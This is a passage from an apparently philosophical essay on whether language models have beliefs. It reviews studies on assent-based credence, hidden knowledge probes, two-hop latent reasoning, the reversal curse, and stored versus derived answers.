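Whether the number measures belief at all depends on how developers trained the model. According to Hofweber and colleagues, a false belief is defective just because it is false. If a model has only learned to predict text, however, its internal states can be false without being defective, as long as they predict the text well. They therefore deny that such a model has beliefs, even if it represents the world. Later training that rewards truthful answers could change this, though they admit that human raters can only reward what they believe is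 true.

They also restrict their account to what they call revealed belief, the belief shown in a model's answers to questions. The account does not work for a model that has learned to lie, because they have no measure of belief independent of what the model says.

Hofweber and colleagues consider it an advantage that the formula applies to every proposition. This is a drawback when distinguishing beliefs from dispositions to believe, because the formula assigns the model a credence in "112 is not divisible by 3" whether or not the model already held a view. Reading the probabilities immediately after the question rules out written reasoning, but the model could still calculate the answer within a single forward pass.

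### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

People show what they believe by what they choose as well as by what they say. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number could account for both in a language model. They gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains:

- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a patient's profile, taken from a US health survey, and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
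- **Werewolf.** The model reads the transcript of a game in which some players have secret roles, and judges whether a certain player is a werewolf.
- **Social science.** The model reads about the two conditions of a survey experiment and judges which one produced the higher average result.

Three of the 16 prompts ask how likely something is, once as a number and twice as multiple choice. The other 13 ask for a decision. In the medical cases, one of these just asks whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 set the threshold for saying yes in three ways. For example, one prompt says to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%. Another says that missing a real case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. A third offers a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. Anyone who wanted the best average result would use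 the same threshold for all three, because 1 / (4 + 1) = 20%.

Smolin and Wilder suppose that behind all 16 answers is a degree of belief z, between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision j, the chance of a yes depends on z as follows:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) and βⱼ > 0.

Together, αⱼ and βⱼ determine the degree of belief above which the model is more likely to answer yes than no, and βⱼ controls how sharply the probability of yes rises around that threshold. With βⱼ = 2 and αⱼ = 2.77, the model is equally likely to answer yes or no when z is 0.2, and answers yes 80% of the time when z is one third. When a prompt asks for a probability as a number, the answer is assumed to vary around z, following a Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ) distribution. A larger φ means less variation.

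They fitted these quantities on some of the cases and made predictions for others. They inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases ranked in the right order (guessing would score 0.5), and by R², the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for.

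For the most capable models, concordance was roughly 0.8 to 0.95 and R² was 60 to 90%. Less capable models scored much lower, though their decisions still followed z weakly and with a lot of noise. They also often accepted a bet only at a higher probability than the one at which they made the equivalent decision described in other terms. This effect was largely absent in the strongest model.

Two further results support the finding. For the best models, the predictions stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder applied them to a domain or a way of setting the terms that they had left out of the fitting. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions, so the models' answers did not seem to come from several unrelated tendencies. In the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, so a researcher with less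 time could ask for that alone.

In a newsletter post, Wilder explains that coherence of this kind matters because there is no use in crediting an agent with beliefs if its response to one situation doesn't help you predict its response to another. The behaviour must also be what one would expect of a roughly rational agent with those beliefs, since plenty of predictable systems have no beliefs. This view is close to interpretationism, and an interpretationist can take the results as strong evidence that capable models have beliefs of some kind.

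### Why coherence does not show an earlier belief

The results don't show that z existed before the prompt. One of the medical prompts describes a 70-year-old man with a body mass index of 24.4 and no diabetes. The model could not have had a belief about that patient before reading this description. The prompts also tell the model to give its reasoning before its answer. So the model probably forms a new estimate 16 separate times, and the estimates agree because the same weights are processing the same description. The weights may well have held general information beforehand, such as that kidney disease is more common in older people.

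The same would happen with a person who knew the digit rule but forgot each question as soon as they answered it. Their answers about 112 would agree with one another and with their plans for seating 112 people in three equal rows, as long as each question prompted them to add the digits.

Smolin and Wilder also ran an experiment that shows models forming estimates as they reason. They used two of the nine models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and 30 cases from each domain. For each case, a model wrote five separate passages of reasoning about how likely the disease, the werewolf or the experimental result was. The researchers then asked for a probability five times from the end of each passage, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

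The choice of reasoning passage typically explained about half of the variation among answers to the same case, so answers that followed the same passage tended to be closer to each other than answers that followed different passages. With the same model and patient profile, one passage might lead to answers near 20% and another to answers near 40%.

In a second version, the researchers had each model write 20 passages per case and gave it all 16 prompts after each passage. They could usually predict an answer better from other answers that followed the same passage than from answers that followed a different one, though the latter still helped. We would expect this if the weights start every instance in much the same state and reasoning then leads each to a slightly different one. The part of z that depends on the passage belongs to the instance and did not exist before the model wrote the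 passage.

### The unconfident examinee

Tests of assent can also miss a belief that a person already has. The Muscovite who disapproved of the purges kept quiet out of fear, but sometimes people do not assent because they cannot tell that they know the answer. In 1966, the philosopher Colin Radford described Jean, a French Canadian who sincerely says that he knows no English history. According to Ambardekar's *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*, Jean needs prompting to answer when a man called Tom quizzes him. He feels that he is guessing, but he gets many answers right, including the year Queen Elizabeth I died, 1603. Radford thought that Jean had known the date without believing it.

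Most philosophers think you can't know something without believing it. David Armstrong replied that Radford's example of Jean was too unclear to test a theory with. Radford answered that perhaps it was clear, and the argument went no further.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, presented evidence from non-philosophers. In their version, Kate has studied hard for a history exam and recited the date of Elizabeth's death to a friend a few hours earlier. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, Kate panics and her mind goes blank. She decides she has to guess, and writes "1603".

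Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel offered passers-by on a university campus a candy bar for reading one story and answering one question. They asked 30 people whether Kate, a character in one of the stories, knew that Elizabeth died in 1603, and 87% said yes. They asked another 30 whether she believed it, and only 37% said yes. They also used four other stories, including one about a driver who forgets that a bridge is closed. Across all five stories, 77% of answers to the knowledge question were yes, compared with 41% of answers to the belief question.

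Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that knowledge is a capacity to get something right, while belief is a tendency to use the information fairly consistently. Kate had the capacity, but she lost the tendency for a minute or so. Another possible explanation is that people avoid "believes" when the stronger word "knows" would be true, much as nobody says that "some" of the guests came when all of them did. The researchers tested this with a version in which Kate writes the wrong year, "1613", so she cannot know it. Only 27% said that she believed it, so this explanation seems wrong.

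Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, reply that Kate believed it all along. On their view, panic masked her belief, as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking when hit. They first confirmed the original result by asking the same people whether Kate knew and whether she believed, and 18 of 35 said that she knew but did not believe. When they then asked whether she still believed it in the sense of holding the information in her mind, even if she could not access it, 28 of 46 said that she both knew and believed.

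That question nearly supplies its own answer, so Rose and Schaffer tried a subtler method. They added Dave, who had studied as much as Kate but was asleep during the exam, and asked about him first. 83% of people said that Dave believed the date while he slept. Rose and Schaffer then asked about Kate in the original words, and 25 of 53 people said that she both knew and believed, while 10 said that she knew without believing. This shift is smaller but more convincing, because nobody had told these people what "believe" meant.

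In another version, Rose and Schaffer asked whether Kate was "disposed to believe" that Elizabeth died in 1603, and 55% of respondents said both that she knew it and that she was disposed to believe it. They treat this as another way of asking about dispositional belief, but for Audi, whether she was disposed to believe it would be a different question from whether she believed it. Rose and Schaffer define dispositional belief as information available to the mind for endorsement, and they allow that a person may have infinitely many such beliefs. A definition that broad could easily include (B).

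This makes no difference in Kate's case, because nobody can work out the year of a queen's death during the last minute of an exam. She is also unlikely to have guessed the year correctly by luck. So whatever led her to write "1603" was in place before she read the question, even if people disagree about whether to call it a belief. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four more studies that count against the view that knowledge requires belief.

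### Answers that a model recognises but does not give

Something similar can happen in a language model. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models hold facts that their answers do not express. They first needed a measure of knowledge that would apply equally to what a model says and to what goes on inside it. For each question, they take every pair made up of a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and see how often a given method of scoring ranks the correct answer higher:

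K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

*External* scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities. One scores an answer by the probability that the model would produce it. Another uses the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct, and closely resembles the Minimal Assent Connection. *Internal* methods may also use the model's activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external one.

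For their internal method, Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe on a model's activations as it read a question and a proposed answer. They trained it mostly on questions the model could already answer, and kept the test facts out of the training data. They tested three small models on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers per question.

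The probe beat every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best external method's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so models seem to differ a lot in how much of their information reaches their answers.

On about 9% of the questions, the model never gave the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. This failure is more extreme than Kate's, because she wrote the right date, whereas these models would almost never have given the right answer.

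One of the questions is who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The right answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and never produced "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above the four wrong ones.

The same example shows a weakness in testing assent. When the researchers asked Gemma whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, it gave "True" a probability of 0.98, and it gave the same probability for the wrong answer, "BMW Group". Someone who had asked only about the right answer would conclude that the model firmly believed it. A researcher should therefore ask about false rivals to a claim as well as the claim itself.

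Hidden knowledge is less clearly a standing belief. The information must come from the weights, since the question does not say who married whom or who published a record. But the probe works only after the model has read the proposed answer. A student who cannot name the capital of Australia may still pick Canberra from a list, either because the list brings back a memory or because the other cities are easy to rule out. In the bus example, the word "Volvo" in the question is also a strong hint.

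Hidden knowledge also does little to satisfy Herrmann and Levinstein's condition that a model must use a representation to guide its output. If the correct answer never appears in 1,000 attempts, the information is hardly guiding the model's answers to that question, though it might affect something else the model does. Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether the models knew related facts, and cost kept them from trying larger models. Their results are good evidence that a model can have information that is missing from its answers, but they do not show whether the models believed what the probe found.

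### Assent counts for the four claims

An invented example shows how much a researcher can learn from the counts. Suppose they ask a model about each of the four claims 100 times, in several wordings, with a new instance each time and no written reasoning. They do the same with a false rival to each claim. The last column estimates the credence defined by the Minimal Assent Connection.

| Claim put to the model | Yes | No | Neither | Yes / (yes + no) |
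|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Paris is the capital of France | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Lyon is the capital of France | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.00 |
| (B) 112 is not divisible by 3 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 111 is not divisible by 3 | 87 | 13 | 0 | 0.87 |
| (C) There are fewer than 16,423 planets in the solar system | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| There are fewer than 6 planets in the solar system | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.00 |
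| (D) The mother of the singer of "Superstition" is Lula Mae Hardaway | 22 | 3 | 75 | 0.88 |
| The mother of the singer of "Superstition" is Katherine Jackson | 5 | 20 | 75 | 0.20 |

The counts for (A) rule out a guess and a general habit of saying yes. A model with even a 3% chance of answering no would say yes 100 times in a row in only about one in 20 such tests. The counts fit a standing belief, but they would also fit a model that worked out the answer each time from other facts, such as where the French president lives. That seems unlikely for Paris, but only because of what we know about the training text, not because of the counts.

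The counts for (C) are identical, although few people would suppose that the model had stored a sentence about 16,423 planets. It might instead compare 8 with 16,423 whenever someone asks. So the counts do not settle the philosophers' dispute about (C), and more trials would not settle it either.

The 90 out of 100 for (B) is not good evidence of firm belief, because the result for 111, which *is* divisible by 3, differs by only three, and chance could easily produce that gap. A model that knew nothing about either number could give these answers if it tended to say that numbers are not divisible by 3, which is true of two numbers out of three. The counts don't exclude a stored fact about 112, but they give no reason to suppose there is one. If the model had said yes to (B) 100 times and never said the same of 111, that would rule out the habit, but the researcher would still have to find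 out whether the model had recalled the answer or worked it out.

The model assents to (D) only 22 times, but when it takes a side, it nearly always accepts Hardaway and usually rejects Jackson, who is Michael Jackson's mother. This pattern is hard to explain as blind guessing, so the low count alone does not show that the model lacks the belief. At least three explanations remain. Developers may have trained the model to avoid questions about people's families, in which case it could believe the claim without stating it. The model may have learned the two halves of the claim separately and combine them only some of the time. Or, like Kate, it may believe the whole claim but often fail to recall it.

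A researcher could test the first possibility by asking about the mothers of other singers. If the model names them readily, a rule against discussing families is a poor explanation. The researcher could then ask, in separate conversations, who sang "Superstition" and who Stevie Wonder's mother was. If the model cannot answer one of these questions, it is unlikely to be combining the two facts. If it answers both easily, it may be combining them, or it may have learned (D) as a single fact.

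## Testing whether an answer was stored or derived when asked

When a model correctly names the mother of the singer of "Superstition", it may have recalled the answer as a single fact or derived it from two facts when asked. Timing the answer does little to distinguish these cases, because every forward pass runs through the same layers. The length of the written reasoning is also unreliable evidence, since a model may write out steps towards an answer it could have given immediately.

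Researchers can stop a neural network from writing out its reasoning, decide what its training text contains, and read or replace its activations between one layer and the next. They cannot do these things to a person, and, as Schwitzgebel argues in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, it is hard to see how anyone could test which of a person's beliefs are stored and which are derived. These methods make such a test possible in a network, at least when the case is clear.

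### Two-hop questions without written reasoning

Answering a two-hop question by combining facts requires an intermediate answer, which for (D) is Stevie Wonder. A model that has to reply immediately can combine facts only in its activations. But a correct reply doesn't show that the model combined them, because its training text may have contained the whole answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. In their data, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing.

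They made 693 pairs of facts like this and trained four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, to give the models examples of combining facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the two separate facts. They learned these facts well and were good at combining them when they wrote out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance when they didn't.

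An instance that writes "Russ is married to Hay" and then names Showing has therefore derived its answer when asked. Its weights stored both facts it needed, but it could combine them only by writing out the intermediate step.

Balesni and colleagues then mixed invented facts with real ones. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional woman, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala, and relied on it already knowing who created Scala. Across 17 sets of facts, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. If it had combined them reliably, it would have answered about 0.99 × 0.65 = 64% of the two-hop questions correctly. Without written reasoning it answered only about 20% correctly, but it must have derived those answers within its activations, because no training text stated who created Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language.

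One possible reason for the failures is that the layers run in a fixed order. To find the birthplace of Russ's spouse in one pass, the network has to look up Hay first and then Showing. If Hay's birthplace is stored in an early layer, the network may already have run that layer by the time the name "Hay" becomes available. But facts scattered at random would be in the right order about half the time, so layer order alone would not reduce the models to chance. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into the layers above them, and the model still failed.

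Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a better explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer network from scratch on artificial facts. It learned to combine two facts if the second had also been the second step of some two-hop question in training. If the second fact had only appeared by itself, the network recalled it perfectly but never used it as a second step. When the network learned a fact by itself, its lower layers found the answer and its upper layers only had to pass it on, so the upper layers did not learn to look up that fact from an intermediate answer. A redesigned network that ran the same layers twice, feeding the results of the first run into the second, could combine facts of every kind.

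Large models now do much better than these experiments might suggest. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, linked real facts through numbers, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few people are likely to have written down that connection, and always giving the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-4 (2023) correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions like this one, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34% of three-hop questions. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

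For the higher scores, Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. This filler contains no information, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute, and it raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60%. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be turned off, so Greenblatt counted any reply that included reasoning as wrong, while acknowledging a small chance that some reasoning went undetected. Stronger models have come out since, but newer models aren't always better at this; Opus 4, for example, did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

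Small models still often fail even the easiest cases. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt contained all the necessary facts. It gave three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, followed by a question. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The best models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of other text came first. By contrast, when Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly. Researchers therefore have to test the model they are asking about, because a result from a smaller or older one may not apply to it.

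### Finding the intermediate answer and changing it

If a model reaches Lula Mae Hardaway by way of Stevie Wonder, there should be some trace of him in its activations. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* looked for one in LLaMA-2, a family of models from 2023. Normally only the last layer's activations go through the step that turns them into token probabilities. The researchers applied that step to earlier layers too, a technique known as the *logit lens*. For the activations x at layer l, at the end of the words "the singer of 'Superstition'", they calculated

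recall(l) = log P("Stevie" | x at layer l),

where "Stevie" stands for the first token of the singer's name. They then changed the song to "Thriller" and checked whether the recall of Stevie Wonder was lower. They did this with 45,595 prompts of 52 types.

Mentioning the right song (or book, or company) increased the recall of the intermediate answer in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. In 60% of cases, adjusting the activations to strengthen that recall brought the model's completion closer to the one it gave when the prompt named Stevie Wonder directly. Both effects occurred together about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Results varied a lot by question type, and for up to 23% of the types, the evidence for both steps was strong in more than 80% of cases. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

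Finding a representation of Stevie Wonder in the activations does not prove that the model used it to reach its answer. Someone who had memorised the name of the singer's mother might still think of the singer on hearing the song. A more informative test is to replace the intermediate answer and see whether the final answer changes.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tried this on two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They asked questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", followed by a row of dots as filler. For 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, they copied what the model had computed at the dots in the first question into its run on the second. With 100 dots, this raised the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and in 13% of pairs the model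 gave that answer outright. The model clearly used information from the dots, but it must also have relied on other positions, because most answers did not switch.

Another of their tasks shows a model that has both facts but fails to combine them. To add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, a model needs 74 and 6. When DeepSeek V3 answered such questions correctly, the researchers could typically read the first number from the activations at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, the two numbers were still there but the sum was missing. Before the question, the model was in a position to reach the sum, but it then failed to. A person who knows the digit rule but slips when adding the digits of 112 fails in much the same way.

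Sometimes a network seems to compute the intermediate answer too late to use it. Brauer and colleagues cite Biran and colleagues (2024), who copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, in effect letting the network use the intermediate answer. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

A researcher could use the same method on (D) by running the model on "The mother of the singer of 'Thriller' is", saving the activations that represent Michael Jackson, and putting them in the same place in a run on the same prompt with "Superstition". If the model now answers "Katherine Jackson", it was using the intermediate answer. If it still answers "Lula Mae Hardaway", it probably has a direct link from the song to the mother. It could also have both routes. According to Balesni and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has circuits for two-hop reasoning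 alongside shortcuts. An answer can therefore be partly retrieved and partly derived, in which case a researcher can at most report how much each route contributed.

### Reversed questions

There is no obvious intermediate answer between France and Paris, so (A) needs a different test. One possible test is to ask for the same fact in reverse. A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can usually say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models that learn a fact in one direction often cannot give it in the other.

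"The Reversal Curse" trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 wordings of each. Some facts always gave the name first, and others the description. The table shows how often the model answered correctly.

| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
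| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers gave the model Barrington's description, it assigned her name no higher a probability than a random name from the data. It is therefore unlikely that the model had the reversed fact but gave it slightly too little probability to output it. Models easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so an inability to make the inference doesn't explain the failure either.

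Berglund and colleagues found a milder version with real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid disclosing personal information, but Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

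Recent work suggests that more training in one direction would not help. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified network and under certain assumptions, that training on the forward facts alone leaves the weights needed for the reverse at zero. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that two other training methods do help. Both hide some of the words in a sentence and train the model to restore them. On the invented celebrities, they raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 86.4% and 45.0%, though each was tested on a different model.

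The improvement seems to come from storing a second fact. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for, accuracy fell back to 0%. The activations for a fact and its reverse were also far apart, and the researchers found no distinctive step from one to the other using a simple classifier. They conclude that the model probably stores the two directions as separate entries, though they do not rule out a more complicated connection.

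Given these results, reversed questions can help test whether a language model stored an answer or derived it when asked. If a model answers a question about B without written reasoning, it has more likely stored "B is A" as well as "A is B" than derived one from the other. We suppose the opposite of a person who has only read "A is B", namely that they derived the answer from what they read.

A model can sometimes derive the reverse by searching for it in written reasoning. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that GPT-4 gave the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the preceding sentence only 0.8% of the time. But it could find the preceding Bible verse by writing down the verse number, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with that number.

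### Applying a rule to a known fact

Claim (B) involves a rule as well as a fact, and Allen-Zhu and Li studied a close equivalent. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, including Anya Briar Forger, born on October 2, 1996. The models could recall almost everyone's birth date. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the models to answer questions such as "Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even month?" about some of these people and tested them on others. They knew the training text did not contain the answers to the test questions because they had written all of it.

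After training on questions about 10,000 people, a model that answered immediately was right 75.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A model also trained to write down the month was right 94.2% of the time when it did so before answering. The difference was larger when the question was which of two people had studied the "luckier" subject, according to an arbitrary ranking of 100 subjects. Even after training on questions about 50,000 people, the model that answered immediately scored 53.9%, little better than chance. Writing down both subjects first raised the score to 99.6%.

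Here we can say with some confidence that the weights stored the subjects and that the model derived the comparison, which it could make only after writing the subjects down. The evidence about birth months is less clear-cut, because with practice on 50,000 people the model's score without writing anything down first rose to 95.3%. The test questions were about other people, so the model had learned to work out the answers within a single pass rather than memorising them.

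Allen-Zhu and Li thought that larger models might not overcome these limits. Early results seemed to support this view, because GPT-4 was barely better than chance at comparing the birth dates of celebrities born between 1900 and 1910. More recent models are much better at combining facts. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0% on questions that required adding two recalled numbers without written reasoning. Both models answered correctly in all 128 attempts when asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168).

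In 2023, if a model correctly answered an unusual question without writing out any steps, it was reasonable to suspect that it had seen the answer before. The best current models may derive such an answer in a single pass, so a researcher who wants to show that it was stored needs other evidence.

### Conclusions reached during training

A claim that appears nowhere in the training text may still be stored, because a model can infer it during training. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known ones. Without writing out its reasoning, the model could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer further questions. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could determine whether the coin was biased. Others, trained only on pairs of numbers x and f(x), could define the function f and calculate its inverse.

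It seems more likely that training linked the city's label to what the model already knew about Paris than that the model stored only the distances and inferred "Paris" when asked. Inferring it when asked would have required comparing several distances in a single pass, while linking the label to Paris during training would have made the remaining distances easier to predict. If so, the weights already held the conclusion at t₀, before anyone asked, even though no document stated it.

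This seems at first to conflict with the reversal curse, in which models don't infer "B is A" from "A is B", even though that inference is far more direct than inferring "Paris" from a list of distances. The reason may be that training changes the weights only in ways that help predict the text. Treating the unnamed city as Paris helps a model predict the next distance, but knowing who directed "A Journey Through Time" doesn't help it predict sentences that always begin with Barrington's name. If this is right, we can't reliably judge whether a model has stored a consequence by how obvious it is to us.

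Berglund and colleagues caution that nobody can directly test whether a model deduced "B is A" during training, because a model learns to predict what people would write and might not output something it had inferred. The probability of the right name did not change, which is evidence against a hidden deduction but doesn't rule one out.

A model may also store a combination of facts because they appear close together in its training text. When Balesni and colleagues put the facts about Russ and Hay in the same training document, Llama answered some of the two-hop questions without written reasoning. They suggest that it had learned to predict Showing directly from Russ's name. An article that names "Superstition" in one paragraph and Stevie Wonder's mother in another could likewise lead a model to store (D), even if no sentence states it.

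Training can also teach a model to derive conclusions without storing them. Balesni and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues (2024), who continued training small networks long after the networks had memorised their data. The networks learned to combine two facts, much as the network trained on modular addition eventually learned a general method, but this ability did not extend to unfamiliar kinds of example.

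Zhang and colleagues tracked a network as it went from memorising answers to combining facts. It soon got its practice questions right but learned to answer new ones only later. At different stages of training, they replaced the network's representation of the intermediate answer in one question with its representation of the same answer in another fact. Early on, this usually made the final answer wrong. Later, the final answer usually stayed correct, so the network had come to represent the same thing in the same way wherever it occurred. The network probably retrieved its answers to the practice questions at first and derived them later, though they were correct throughout. A finding that a model stores or derives a claim therefore applies only to the version of the weights that the researcher tested.

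### Information available for one task and not another

Most people have to think when asked for an English word that ends in "mt", although they know the word "dreamt" and can spell it. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, use this puzzle to argue that explaining what a person does requires knowing both what information they have and which tasks it is available for. In their view, people who solve the puzzle already knew that "dreamt" ends in "mt". Solving it makes this information available for finding a word by its ending.

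They record this in an *access table*, which lists situations and the information a person can use in each. One of their examples is Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If you mention her name, he immediately says where she lives. If you ask who lives in 23-H, he groans and says that he knows but can't produce the name. An access table for GPT-4 would be similar, given what Berglund and colleagues found. The last row is a guess, based on the question including the name that the model can work from.

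| Task | Information available |
|---|---|
| Name Tom Cruise's mother | Mary Lee Pfeiffer is his mother |
| Name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son | Nothing relevant |
| Say whether Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother | Probably that she is |

The table lets us avoid a pointless argument about whether GPT-4 "really" knew the fact. It also shows that asking for a yes or no can be misleading, because a model could assent to the full sentence every time and still be unable to use the information when given only the mother's name.

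Elga and Rayo compare Jack's memory to a phone book, which makes it easy to find a number from a name but not a name from a number. Easily finding names from numbers takes a second book, with the same listings sorted by number. The comparison suits language models even better than it suits Jack, because Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a model that can answer in both directions seems to have a second entry.

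Elga and Rayo also challenge anyone who says that Jack doesn't believe his neighbour lives in 23-H until he hears her name to say what about him beforehand explains his quick answer. If the reply is that he had a memory but not yet a belief, one still has to say which questions bring the memory back, and that amounts to using an access table. Audi could accept this, since he thinks something other than an earlier belief can explain a quick answer.

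Access tables do not show whether an answer was stored or derived, and Elga and Rayo don't intend them to. They borrow an analogy from the logician Rohit Parikh, in which a bookshop's customers care whether a book arrives quickly, not whether it came from a warehouse or was printed on demand. Similarly, a developer who only wants to predict a model's behaviour may not need to know whether its answers were stored or derived. But someone who wants to know what the model already believed has to examine what it had stored before it was asked.

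The model of access has a more ambitious use in logic and mathematics. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) models a single state of mind as several sets of degrees of belief, each for a different kind of choice. In this model, new batches of obvious logical information become available as a person's attention shifts. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who is sympathetic to models like this, says that when he overlooks an easy checkmate, his problem is "one of access, not ignorance".

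One could also describe a failure of access in a person who tries to put 112 chairs in three equal rows, but this seems less natural than it does for "dreamt". Anyone who can spell "dreamt" already has its last two letters in the right order, whereas someone who knows the digit rule still has to calculate the digit sum of 112. Calling this a failure of access assumes that the answer was already in the person's mind, which Audi denies. With a network, researchers can at least look for the digit sum before and after the question.

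### Predicting how often a model should succeed

Suppose that a researcher asks a model 1,000 questions like (D), each about the mother of the singer of some song. Asked separately, the model names the right singer for 90% of the songs and the right mother for 80% of the singers. If the two kinds of knowledge are independent and the model never makes a mistake in combining them, it should answer

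0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72,

or 72% of the two-hop questions. Allen-Zhu and Li made a similar calculation for models that wrote down two people's birth months before subtracting one from the other. From the models' success at recalling one month, and allowing for lucky guesses, they predicted a score of 64.2%. The actual score was 61.5%.

Suppose that the model answers 70% of the two-hop questions without written reasoning. This is close to the prediction, so the model may well be combining the facts. But it may have stored 70% of the complete answers. Both explanations fit the total, so the researcher has to check which questions the model got right. The last column of the next table assumes that whether the model has stored a complete answer is unrelated to whether it knows the two facts behind it.

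| What the model can recall | Questions | Correct if it combines facts | Correct if it stored complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer and mother | 720 | 700 | 504 |
| Singer only | 180 | 0 | 126 |
| Mother only | 80 | 0 | 56 |
| Neither | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |

If a model often names the right mother for songs whose singer it cannot identify, it is not deriving those answers from the singer's identity. Real results would be less tidy, because a model is likely to know a lot about famous singers and little about obscure ones. This also makes the figure of 720 only an estimate. With these two success rates, the model could know both facts needed for anywhere from 700 to 800 answers, so the researcher should count them instead of multiplying the rates. Apart from lucky guesses, combining facts could not produce a score above 80%, so a higher score would show that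 the model reached some answers another way.

With a score of 10%, by contrast, the model would give only 100 correct answers despite having stored both halves of about 720. On at least 620 questions, it would have both facts and not reach the conclusion. We shouldn't say that it believed those 620 conclusions just because they follow from what it has stored. The 100 correct answers are harder to interpret. The model may have stored them as complete answers because many people had written about those singers, or it may sometimes combine two facts. Checking whether it can identify the singers of those songs would help here too.

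A rise in the score from 10% to 70% when the model writes out its reasoning is good evidence that it derives most of its answers when asked. The halves of each answer were already in the weights, but for about 600 of the questions the model had to write something down before it could give the whole answer. In Audi's terms, it was only disposed to believe these conclusions.

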